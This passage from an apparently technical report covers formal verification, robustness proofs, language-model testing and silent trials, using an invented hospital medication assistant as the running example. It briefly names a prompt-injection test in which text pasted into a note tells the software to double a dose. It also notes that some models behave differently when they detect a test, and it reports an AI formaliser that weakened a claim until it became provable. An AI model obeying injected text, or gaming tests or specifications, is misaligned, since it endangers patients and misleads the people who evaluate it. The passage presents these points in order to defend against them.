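*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar. Customers use a version written in 15,693 lines of Rust. The team also wrote a much simpler model in 1,673 lines of Lean and proved seven properties of it, including that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. The proofs took 5,714 lines, or about 3.4 for every line of the model.

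While writing the proofs, the team found four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for errors before anyone uses them. One bug would have made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

These proofs are about the Lean model. The team judged that tools for proving things about Rust code directly were not yet good enough, so they used differential testing, which runs the model and the Rust code on millions of random inputs and looks for disagreements. This exposed 10 more bugs. Some were in the model, which wrongly rejected one valid form of internet address, so the tests improved the specification as well as the code. The team also tested properties of the Rust code directly with random inputs and found another 11 bugs. Eight of these involved components without a Lean model, either the parser,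 which reads policies, or the formatter, which tidies their layout.

Because the tests covered far more code, the totals of 4 bugs found by proof and 21 by testing don't show that testing is the better method. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. One was an error in the Rust code that decides whether a user belongs to a group. No random input triggered it, and a proof about the model couldn't have revealed it. The developers have since fixed all nine bugs.

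Cedar has a problem similar to the missing weight. If a policy refers to information that a request lacks, evaluating the policy causes an error, and Cedar ignores the policy. If it was a forbid policy, Cedar may then allow a request that the policy's author meant to block. The validator can reject such policies in advance. The team proved that policies the validator accepts never cause this kind of error, provided the request has the declared format.

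### Model checking a robot's safety controller

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to an illustrative robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. In both cases it ignores the operator's commands.

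The researchers described the controller in RoboChart, a notation for robot software, and analysed it with the model checker FDR4. The tool explored 209 states and 415 transitions. It confirmed that the controller can never get stuck and that it is deterministic, meaning the same events always lead to the same response.

They then used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Their model gives the robot a 1 percent chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. Over four moves, the chance of entering one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent. The 1 percent is assumed rather than measured, and if the true figure were 2 percent, the result would be about 7.8 percent. A hospital could use PRISM to combine the error rates of the medication assistant's parts, but it would first have to measure those rates.

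One PRISM property in the study also shows how easily a formula can differ from its intended meaning. It is described as requiring that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower mode, but the printed formula requires that the robot will certainly, at least once, be in its slower mode during warning-level radiation. A robot that never met any radiation would therefore fail, while one that slowed down at the first warning and ignored every later one would pass.

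Abeywickrama and colleagues built a plugin that reruns PRISM whenever someone saves a change to the formulas and regenerates the matching part of the safety argument. This prevents copying errors, but a wrong formula would go straight into the argument. The study covers only models made at design time, so it doesn't show how a real robot would behave.

### Has AI made proofs cheap?

Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Lim and colleagues estimated that the kernel took roughly 2 person-years to build and 20 to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, since a language model's mistakes in a proof are harmless if the checker rejects them. Less than a year later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not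 Verifiable*, wrote that AI had made formal verification mainstream.

The best evidence on how much work verification takes comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They verified xv6, an operating system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, including the time to develop their method. AI agents helped write the 1.6 million lines of proof. Even if both authors worked every day, this would be under seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different properties, and the figure leaves out the cost of running the AI. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did a lot of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

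The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. The main theorem limits what the system may output but doesn't require it to output anything, so the researchers also ran the system to confirm that it responds.

AI has also made it possible to prove properties of many programs at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Lim and colleagues explain that the project reused existing fuzz tests, which feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. An AI agent then proved that each test would never crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The project found hundreds of bugs without anyone writing a new specification.

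Reusing the tests also limited what the proofs covered. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data in pieces. The test opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof correctly shows that this sequence never crashes. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. For 29 of the libraries, the original tests called an average of 22.1 percent of the available functions. Lim and colleagues used AI to write broader tests that call 89.3 percent. These tests are harder to prove, and the team has released them as challenges for others.

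They conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. Tolmach and Klaus agree. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in the question, but they cite other researchers' results. In one study, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal versions of mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another, an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim no longer applied to anything and became provable.

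The same mistake could easily happen with the dose rule. If an AI agent could not prove the case where the weight is missing, it could assume that every patient has a recorded weight. The checker would then accept the proof, but the bug would remain.

Writing proofs hasn't become trivial, though. On the *Vero* (2026) benchmark, where agents must build whole verified programs, GPT-5.5 proved about 87 percent of the individual specifications, which is not the same as completing 87 percent of the programs. For small components, the difficulty seems to have moved mostly to writing the specification, while for large systems the proofs are still difficult too. The dose rule was always easy to prove. The main benefit of AI for the hospital is that it may now be practical to prove things about the code around the rule, such as the part that fetches the weight.

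### Does a proved gate make the system safe?

To get from a proved gate to a safe medication assistant, the hospital needs four premises:

1. The specification captures the hazard.
2. The running code is what the engineers proved.
3. The inputs meet the proof's assumptions.
4. Nothing can bypass the gate.

The proof rules out only the hazards that the specification captures. The dose rule considers one order at a time. If two doctors each order 500 milligrams of a drug for the same 60-kilogram patient, both orders are below the 600-milligram limit, but the patient may get 1,000 milligrams in an hour, which the proof does not rule out. The hospital could add a property that limits the total dose over 24 hours. To find other omissions, pharmacists could list orders they know to be dangerous, and engineers could check which of them the specification allows. This works only for dangers that the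 pharmacists think of, so the list should draw on the hazard log and past incidents.

A proof about a formal model of a program may not apply to the code that actually runs. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper on the method Etcd uses. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on matching the real code. *Specula* (2026) also reports that AI-written formal models often leave out important behaviour and include states that the real system never reaches.

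Differential testing, as in Cedar, is a remedy that takes fairly little effort. Proving the property of the compiled program, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6, is a stronger remedy because a compiler mistake can't invalidate the result. They still had to rely on a model of the processor, and they found a bug in the official model. The hospital also needs to make sure it installs the proved version. It could record a digital fingerprint of that version and configure the server to start only a version that matches.

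**The inputs meet the proof's assumptions.** Tan makes every guarantee conditional on valid inputs and treats the question of whether earlier steps deliver them as a separate one. Suppose that the hospital departs from the design in which the gate fetches the weight from the records, and lets the language model read it from the doctor's note. The model misreads the weight in 0.2 percent of orders, and 5 percent of these misreadings let an unsafe dose through. The rate of unsafe orders from this cause alone is

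0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. This uses up the assistant's whole target and amounts to 14.6 unsafe orders a year, even though the proof is correct.

Improving the proof would not help, because the recorded weight is wrong. The hospital could go back to fetching the weight from the records, but somebody has to type it in there too, so the hospital would also need to check the number itself. For example, the gate could hold any order whose weight differs by more than 20 percent from the one recorded at the patient's last visit. If this stopped 80 percent of the unsafe orders, about 2.9 a year would remain. The 80 percent is hypothetical, like the other figures, and the hospital would have to measure them all. New patients have no earlier weight, so a nurse would need to weigh them again or confirm the number.

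Abeywickrama and colleagues report that no operator command can bypass the robot's safety controller in the two restricted modes. This holds in their model, where every command passes through the controller, but a real robot might also have a maintenance port that the model leaves out. The xv6 theorem has a similar limit. It covers what the system displays when someone uses the verified command shell, but not what it displays after a user overwrites the shell with another file.

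In the hospital, an older program might still be able to write orders directly to the pharmacist's list. To prevent this, only the gate should have permission to write to that list. If the hospital expressed its permissions in a language like Cedar, a solver could check whether the policies let any other user or program add an order. The solver would cover only requests that go through the access system, so testers should also try to add orders by other routes, such as a database administrator's account. Orders that doctors phone in to the ward never reach the software, so the hospital needs a separate check for them.

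## Verification of learned components by testing and bounded proof

The proved gate in the medication assistant stops doses above the weight limit, but it can't check whether the language model read the doctor's note correctly. Nobody can fully specify that task, because the specification would have to give the right draft for every note a doctor might write. A team can still set targets and measure the model against them, and most verification of learned components takes this form. For some neural networks, engineers can also prove that the answer stays the same for every input in a small region.

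### Measuring against a target, group by group

Models can memorise their training examples, so engineers test them on data kept out of training. A hospital that buys a language model doesn't control the training data, but it can set aside test notes that it doesn't use to choose the model or write its instructions. It should split the notes by patient, since successive notes about one patient often repeat the same drugs and doses.

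In the invented example, the model may make at most 1 unsafe error of a kind the gate can't catch per 10,000 drafts. Suppose the hospital runs the model on 30,000 old notes and finds no such error. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The hospital can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the target for notes like these.

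The test gives much weaker evidence about small groups. If 1 percent of the notes are for rarely used drugs, the test includes only 300 of them, and finding no errors in those rules out only error rates above about 1 in 100, which is 100 times the target. The hospital sees about four orders for these drugs a day, so collecting 30,000 would take more than 20 years. It could accept a weaker claim for rare drugs, or leave those orders to the pharmacist.

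The hazard log is a good source of groups to test, such as patients with failing kidneys, very light patients or drugs with similar names. The team should choose the groups before seeing the results. If it compares 20 groups and each comparison independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent, so the team should retest any group with unusually bad results on fresh notes.

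### Proving that small changes don't alter the answer

A neural network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of that input. The distance is usually the largest change to any one number in the input.

For example, a network with two inputs, a and b, could compute one output, y = 2a − b, where the answer is "yes" if y is positive and "no" otherwise. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, y is 1.5, so the answer is "yes". Interval bounds give the lowest and highest values y can take for inputs near these.

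| ε | Range of a | Range of b | Lowest y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 | 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 | 3.2 + 0.1 = 3.3 |

The lowest value of y is 1.5 − 3ε, so the proof works for any ε below 0.5. For ε = 0.1, y is always positive, which proves the answer for infinitely many inputs. For ε = 0.6, the range of y includes negative numbers, so the proof fails.

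This network produces the value −0.3 at a = 0.4 and b = 1.1. With more layers, the bounds can include values the network never produces. For example, if two neurons both output a and a later neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But with a between 0.9 and 1.1, simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two copies as unrelated. A failed proof therefore doesn't always mean the network is fragile.

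Better tools track how values depend on one another and split hard problems into cases. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the tool can analyse the two cases separately, but 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion combinations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. Tools for large networks therefore usually cannot prove every true property.

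Local robustness also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and keeps doing so after every small change to the image, is locally robust.

### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition provides the best evidence of what these tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. For each problem, a tool must prove a given property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent. The second-place tool, which two researchers built in two months using the AI coding program Claude Code, solved 3,108.

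The table shows the winner's results on four of the 24 sets of problems. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Task | Parameters per network | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | About 4,000 | 418 proved and 662 refuted, out of 1,080 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 proved, out of 200 |
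| Classifying photographs with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 proved, out of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but it had only 18 problems, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The much smaller transformers, which use the same basic design as today's language models, were harder, partly because the people who set those problems had removed the easy ones. The overall figure of 94 percent is also inflated, because nearly a third of the problems involved the tiny sentence classifiers.

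Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. On other problems, Ladner and colleagues counted 10 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from ACT. The winning tool made one error. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof. They hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, as engineers already do for ordinary software.

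Training for robustness can also reduce accuracy. One network in the competition was trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in small photographs. It classified 83.5 percent of the test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.0 percent both correct and robust, and ran out of time on another 6.6 percent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2 percent correctly, with 35.5 percent proved both correct and robust.

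### Why the proofs stop short of language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition are the closest match to the medication assistant, because one was trained on medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts the sentence into one of two classes. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box that contained all the lists, and tested whether the tools could prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the box.

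The proof covers only the small classifier, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may not match any real sentence, so the 662 refutations don't mean that 662 sentences have harmful rewordings. A hospital could use a small network like this to send suspicious notes to the pharmacist, but proofs about the network wouldn't show that the assistant copies doses correctly.

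Proving a property for every possible note is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier which treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 pieces. The size of a change in text is also a poor measure of whether it is harmless, since adding a zero to a dose changes only one character but should change the draft.

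Researchers have made some progress in verifying parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified properties of GPT-2's attention layers, which combine information from different words. GPT-2 is an old model with 124 million parameters, close to the size of VGGNet16. The results cover individual layers, not the text that the model writes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main proof methods still apply only to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

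For now, the hospital could restrict the inputs enough to test them all. If some orders always follow the pattern "drug, dose, unit", with 500 drugs, 40 doses and 5 ways of writing the unit, there are 100,000 possible notes, and the hospital could run the model on every one. This wouldn't cover notes that depart from the pattern, and the model might still answer differently on a second run.

### Testing a language model under changed conditions

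Proofs don't cover free text, so engineers change the conditions in ways that shouldn't affect the result and check whether it stays the same. The examples are invented.

| Test | Example for the medication assistant | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "1 g four times a day" becomes "four daily doses of 1 g" | Same draft |
| Format | The records system writes dates differently | Same draft |
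| Tool fault | The approved drug list doesn't load | A retry or a refusal, not a guess |
| Adversarial | Text pasted into the note tells the software to double the dose | Dose unchanged |
| Output structure | The draft has an empty frequency field | The gate rejects it |
| Repeated runs | The model reads the same note eight times | Same draft each time |

In 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models using versions of most of these, but no adversarial attacks. They made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent and changed details such as date formats and field names. Most models scored near the maximum on both tests, but many still performed worse when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues caution that agents meet a wider range of faults and format changes in practice.

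Their robustness score compares only overall accuracy with and without the change. If rewording makes a model fail five tasks it used to pass and pass five it used to fail, the score is still a perfect 1. The hospital should therefore also count how many drafts change.

The tests also covered whether agents can predict their own failures. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than older models' was. But on the general-assistant tasks, models have not become noticeably better at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. A model that reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which drafts to check. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount,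 which is a worrying kind of error for software that copies doses.

Checks on output structure take little effort and can reveal a lot. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries in JSON, a common data format. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. The developers then had ordinary software copy facts such as times and severity levels, and used the language model only for judgements. Compliance rose to 47 percent. All the remaining failures came from logs in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, and further fixes raised compliance to 100 percent.

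The test used only 15 synthetic logs. Even with 15 passes out of 15, the true pass rate could be as low as about 82 percent, and the developers seem to have used the same logs to find and fix the faults. A structure check also can't detect a misread dose.

Repeated runs show whether a success was luck. Suppose doctors use a certain abbreviation eight times a day and a model handles it correctly 95 percent of the time. If the runs are independent, the model gets all eight right on only 66 percent of days (0.95⁸) and makes at least one error on the other third. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of all-of-*k* result alongside averages. Five runs per note, the number Rabanser and colleagues used per task, are enough to compare models but not to show that a model handles a particular note reliably, because a model that passes all five could still have a true success rate of only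 55 percent.

### Why neuron coverage failed

Testers measure code coverage because a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs. Neuron coverage is the counterpart for neural networks, and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a neuron as covered if at least one test activates it.

Full coverage is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100 percent of the neurons, and notes that faults can remain after full coverage. In the small network above, if the neuron counts as active whenever y is positive, the single test a = 1, b = 0.5 achieves full coverage, yet the answer still flips at a = 0.4, b = 1.1. A line of code usually does the same thing each time it runs, whereas a neuron's effect depends on how strongly it is active and what the other neurons are doing.

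More refined measures might not solve the problem. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports that early experiments found no significant correlation between coverage measures and either performance or resistance to attack. It adds that a test set might achieve high coverage simply because it shares the training set's biases. If neither set contains notes about a new drug, the tests could activate every neuron without showing how the model handles such notes.

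*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards covering meaningful situations instead, such as combinations of objects, movements and surroundings for a robot. For the hospital, this would be a list of combinations of drug types, wards, note styles and patient conditions, with the number of tests for each. Pharmacists can see what is missing from such a list, but not from a percentage of neurons covered.

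### Faulty graders and leaked test items

A measured error rate also includes mistakes made by the people or software grading the answers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher across the models on the 26 tasks they kept. The models also seemed better calibrated, because a faulty answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is confident and correct.

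The hospital's target is one error per 10,000 drafts, so even rare mistakes in the pharmacists' agreed orders could make a model that meets it appear to fail. If those orders are wrong for one in 1,000 notes, a perfect model would appear to make 10 errors per 10,000 drafts. Someone therefore has to review each disagreement between the model and the agreed orders before counting it as a model error.

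A second language model could do the first round of marking. Suppose it flags 95 percent of unsafe drafts and 0.5 percent of safe ones. On 30,000 drafts it would raise about 150 false alarms, which pharmacists could read in a day or two. To make up for the 5 percent of unsafe drafts it misses, the hospital would need about 31,600 notes instead of 30,000. But the hospital would have to estimate the 95 percent by planting known errors, and the model may be worse at spotting real ones. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge safety violations, and listed its reliability among their study's limitations.

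Leakage occurs when test items end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce memorised answers, in which case its score overstates how well it will do on new cases. Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variants of each task. The hospital's own notes are probably safer than a public benchmark, provided that the hospital never published them and its contract stops the supplier from training on them. The hospital could also have pharmacists write new notes with different drugs and doses, and compare the scores. A large drop on the new notes would suggest leakage, although they might also be harder. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which new notes alone won't prevent.

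### Adversarial testing and the standards

Adversarial testers search for inputs that make a system fail. Finding one proves that the system has a weakness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it has none. The verification competition includes a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winning tool found 45 of them, while a simple tool that relies on a standard attack found none. This is close to a worst case, because the counterexamples were designed to evade that kind of attack, but a hospital's testers won't know which failures their attacks miss either. New attacks also keep appearing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* counts more than 400 papers on attacks on language models from 2023 to 2025, and more than 200 on defences.

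Adversarial testing can be verification or validation, depending on what the testers compare the results with. If a hospital requires that instructions hidden in a note never change a dose, testing the system with 500 known attacks is verification. If a pharmacist and a security expert spend a day looking for any way to hurt a patient, that is validation, because they may find a danger that no requirement mentions. The hospital can then write a requirement for it and add the attack to its regular tests.

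The international standards don't settle the question. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025) tells testers to choose techniques according to risk. ISO/IEC cover adversarial testing by red teams in Part 7, separately from verification and validation in Part 3.

Part 3 (42119-3) is still a draft. The 2025 text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which includes benchmarking and calibration measures. It presents these as complements to testing and doesn't prescribe one approach for all AI systems. Formal methods can start early and continue throughout development, while simulation requires a prototype. After a vote that ended in September 2025, the draft went back to its committee. The latest dated step was on 6 February 2026, when a second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI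 — Part 3* (2026), was registered for formal approval.

The standard on proofs is further along. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. It came out on 1 August 2023, and the British standards body BSI lists it as current. The hospital could use it for a small classifier that screens notes, but would still have to rely mainly on tests for the language model.

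## Validation of language models in shadow mode

Tests on old notes show how the medication assistant would have performed with last year's doctors, drugs and records. To see how it performs with current ones, the hospital can run it in shadow mode, on live orders but with its drafts hidden from staff. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that such a silent trial can also test data security, risk thresholds, the fit with existing work and fairness among local patients.

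### How shadow mode differs from replay, pilots and releases

Several other methods also use real cases. They differ in whether the cases are live and whether the outputs can affect anyone.

| Method | What happens | Can outputs affect patients? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The assistant drafts orders from old notes | No | Errors on past cases |
| Shadow mode | It drafts orders from live notes, unseen by staff | No | Errors on current cases, and faults in the live connections |
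| Supervised pilot | A few pharmacists use the drafts, with extra checks | Yes | How people respond to the drafts |
| Canary release | A small share of users gets the new version | Yes | Serious faults, before they reach everyone |
| A/B test | Chance decides which orders go through the new version | Yes | Whether the new version causes better or worse results |

Replay is easy to confuse with shadow mode. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses the term "shadow-mode" for its evaluation, but the evaluation is a replay because it compared a model's antibiotic choices with clinicians' choices in 493 past admissions. The model's choices agreed more closely with a set of prescribing rules than the clinicians' did. The paper recommends a shadow-mode study on live cases next, followed by a trial in which clinicians use the model.

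A model can perform much worse on live records than on old ones. *The silent trial* describes a medical prediction model that scored 0.90 on old data and 0.50 on live data. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. After the researchers dealt with drift and possible bias and added clinical information, the model scored 0.85 on data from one silent trial and 0.91 on data from another. In *DEPLOYR*, 12 silently running classifiers generally scored several percentage points lower on live data than on old data. Possible causes included drift, imperfect matching between data sources, and data that seemed available but could not be reached in live use.

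Neither study used a language model, but the same faults could affect one. For example, last year's records contain a weight for nearly every patient, but at nine in the morning a nurse may not have entered the weight yet. The gate would then reject many more drafts than the replay suggested.

Replay is still useful because it is fast and can cover very many cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses recorded ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series will misbehave after release. For one model, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcomes. Most experiments left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. A hospital that builds its own program on such a model would therefore need to replay its own notes.

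### Validation or deployment?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats shadow mode as a step in deployment, after offline tests, simulator tests and replay, and before a canary release and then full release. This makes sense for the engineers who install the software, because they need live connections and logs at this point.

Validation requires observing the medication assistant in its intended setting, and shadow mode is the first chance to do so. Nobody depends on the drafts yet, so the hospital can still change the design or choose another model. Shadow mode therefore belongs to validation, even if the installation work looks like deployment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly makes silent evaluation a separate stage before clinical use.

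Some of the work in a silent trial is still verification, such as counting the drafts that fit the written definition of "unsafe". Shadow mode also can't complete the validation, because the pharmacists who will use the drafts don't see them during the trial.

### Running a silent trial

For the medication assistant, the procedure could have six steps:

1. Copy each note to the assistant when the doctor saves it, and let the gate fetch the weight recorded at that moment.
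2. Remove the assistant's permission to add orders, send messages or change records.
3. Record the inputs, the model version, the draft, the gate's decision and the time taken.
4. Have pharmacists who did not handle the order judge the draft, without telling them who or what wrote it.
5. Have them judge the order that staff actually wrote in the same way.
6. Apply acceptance rules that the hospital fixed before the trial.

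The hospital should test step 2 by trying to make the assistant do something visible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, a language-model tool that advises clinicians in Kenyan clinics. A temporary configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool, which led to 45 protocol violations before staff corrected it. In a silent trial, the same error could show unchecked drafts to a pharmacist.

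Blind judging matters because pharmacists may be stricter or more lenient if they know that software wrote an order. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared pairs of summaries from 99 visits, one by a model and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. Style can reveal who wrote an order, so the hospital should show both orders on the same form. Judges should also see only what was known when the order was written, because a patient's later recovery can make a bad order look reasonable.

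Without step 5, the hospital can't tell whether the assistant is better or worse than current practice. If judges found 3 unsafe orders per 10,000 among those written by staff, an assistant that passed 1.5 per 10,000 would miss its target but might still make patients safer. While making the comparison, judges may also find that a real patient is about to get a dangerous order. The hospital has to decide in advance who will warn the ward, and judges need to see orders within hours for the warning to help. A warning means the trial affects that patient's care, but that is clearly better than withholding the warning to protect the experiment.

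The acceptance rules might require that the software pass no potentially fatal order, that its unsafe rate be shown to be below 1 in 10,000, and that it produce a draft within ten seconds. If the hospital wrote the rules after seeing the results, it could easily find a reason to excuse each failure. The orthopaedic guide also requires an assessment of bias across patient groups and documented stress tests with difficult inputs before clinical use.

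### How many orders must experts judge?

Suppose that experts judge *n* independent orders and find no unsafe ones among those the software passed. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = 3.00 and *p* = 3/*n*.

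For the target of 1 in 10,000, this gives 30,000 judged orders without a failure, the same number as in the test on old notes. If the hospital finds one failure, it needs about 47,400 orders in total, because the chance of finding at most one failure, (1 + *np*)e^(−*np*), falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 4.74.

| Unsafe orders found | Judged orders needed | Days if experts judge all 400 a day | Days if they judge a random tenth |
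|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 75 | 750 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 119 | 1,185 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 158 | 1,575 |

A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each order needs 1,000 hours to judge 30,000 drafts once. Judging only a tenth of the orders reduces the daily work but extends the trial beyond two years, by which time the supplier may well have withdrawn the model.

The test is also hard for a good system to pass, so a failed test doesn't prove that the assistant misses its target. If the assistant's true rate were half the target, experts would find 1.5 unsafe orders in 30,000 on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 22 percent. For an 80 percent chance of passing with no unsafe orders, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

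If the hospital decides to extend the test to 47,400 orders only after seeing a failure, the 95 percent confidence no longer holds. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing at 30,000 orders with no failures, and about a 2.6 percent chance of having one failure by then and passing at 47,400 with no more. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6 percent, and further extensions would raise it again. The hospital should either fix the number of orders in advance or plan the extension and require somewhat more orders at each stage.

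### Dependent orders, imperfect judges and targeted samples

The calculation assumes independent orders, but one doctor may use the same abbreviation many times. The formula for correlated voters gives a rough correction. If orders come in groups of *m* and failures within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* orders provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 orders are equivalent to about 15,800 independent ones. To match 30,000 independent orders, the hospital would need 57,000 orders, which would take 143 days.

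No formula can correct for conditions that didn't occur during the trial. If the 75 days fall between two intakes of new doctors, the trial data won't reflect the new doctors' habits. Extending a silent trial to include an intake is probably worthwhile, even if the hospital already has enough orders.

Judges also miss errors. If they detect 80 percent of unsafe orders, the upper bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*), so the hospital needs 37,500 orders, or 94 days. A language model could save some of this work by doing the first round of marking. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, this would have cut one physician's review time from 24 hours to 12.2 while keeping sensitivity (the share of true cases found) above 80 percent. With similar figures, the hospital could judge 25 percent more orders and still cut review time by over a third.

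Experts could also save work by judging only the drafts that differ from the orders staff wrote. If 10 percent differ, they would read 3,000 of the 30,000 drafts. The other 27,000 could still contain errors that the model and the staff both made, such as a normal dose for a patient with failing kidneys. If experts also judged a random 2,700 of these and found nothing unsafe, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe drafts among them would be 3/2,700, or 11 per 10,000, which is far above the target. The claim of 1 in 10,000 would then depend mostly on assuming that matching drafts are safe.

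Targeted samples are better for finding dangers than for estimating rates. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* tested models on synthetic cases of kidney disease. It argues that silent trials can catch drift and integration problems but do not show how a model behaves in different kinds of clinical decision. It recommends deliberately testing cases where the guidelines are uncertain, because models differ most there. Pharmacists could write 200 notes about patients whose kidney function is just above or below the threshold for changing a dose. The results wouldn't count towards the 30,000, but a cluster of errors would be a reason to exclude these patients.

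### What published silent trials measure

Hospitals that want to follow an established method will find little agreement on how to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. These papers varied widely in their terms, their reasons for running a trial and their reporting. The overwhelming majority reported technical scores such as precision. Far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The papers also included relatively little information about users.

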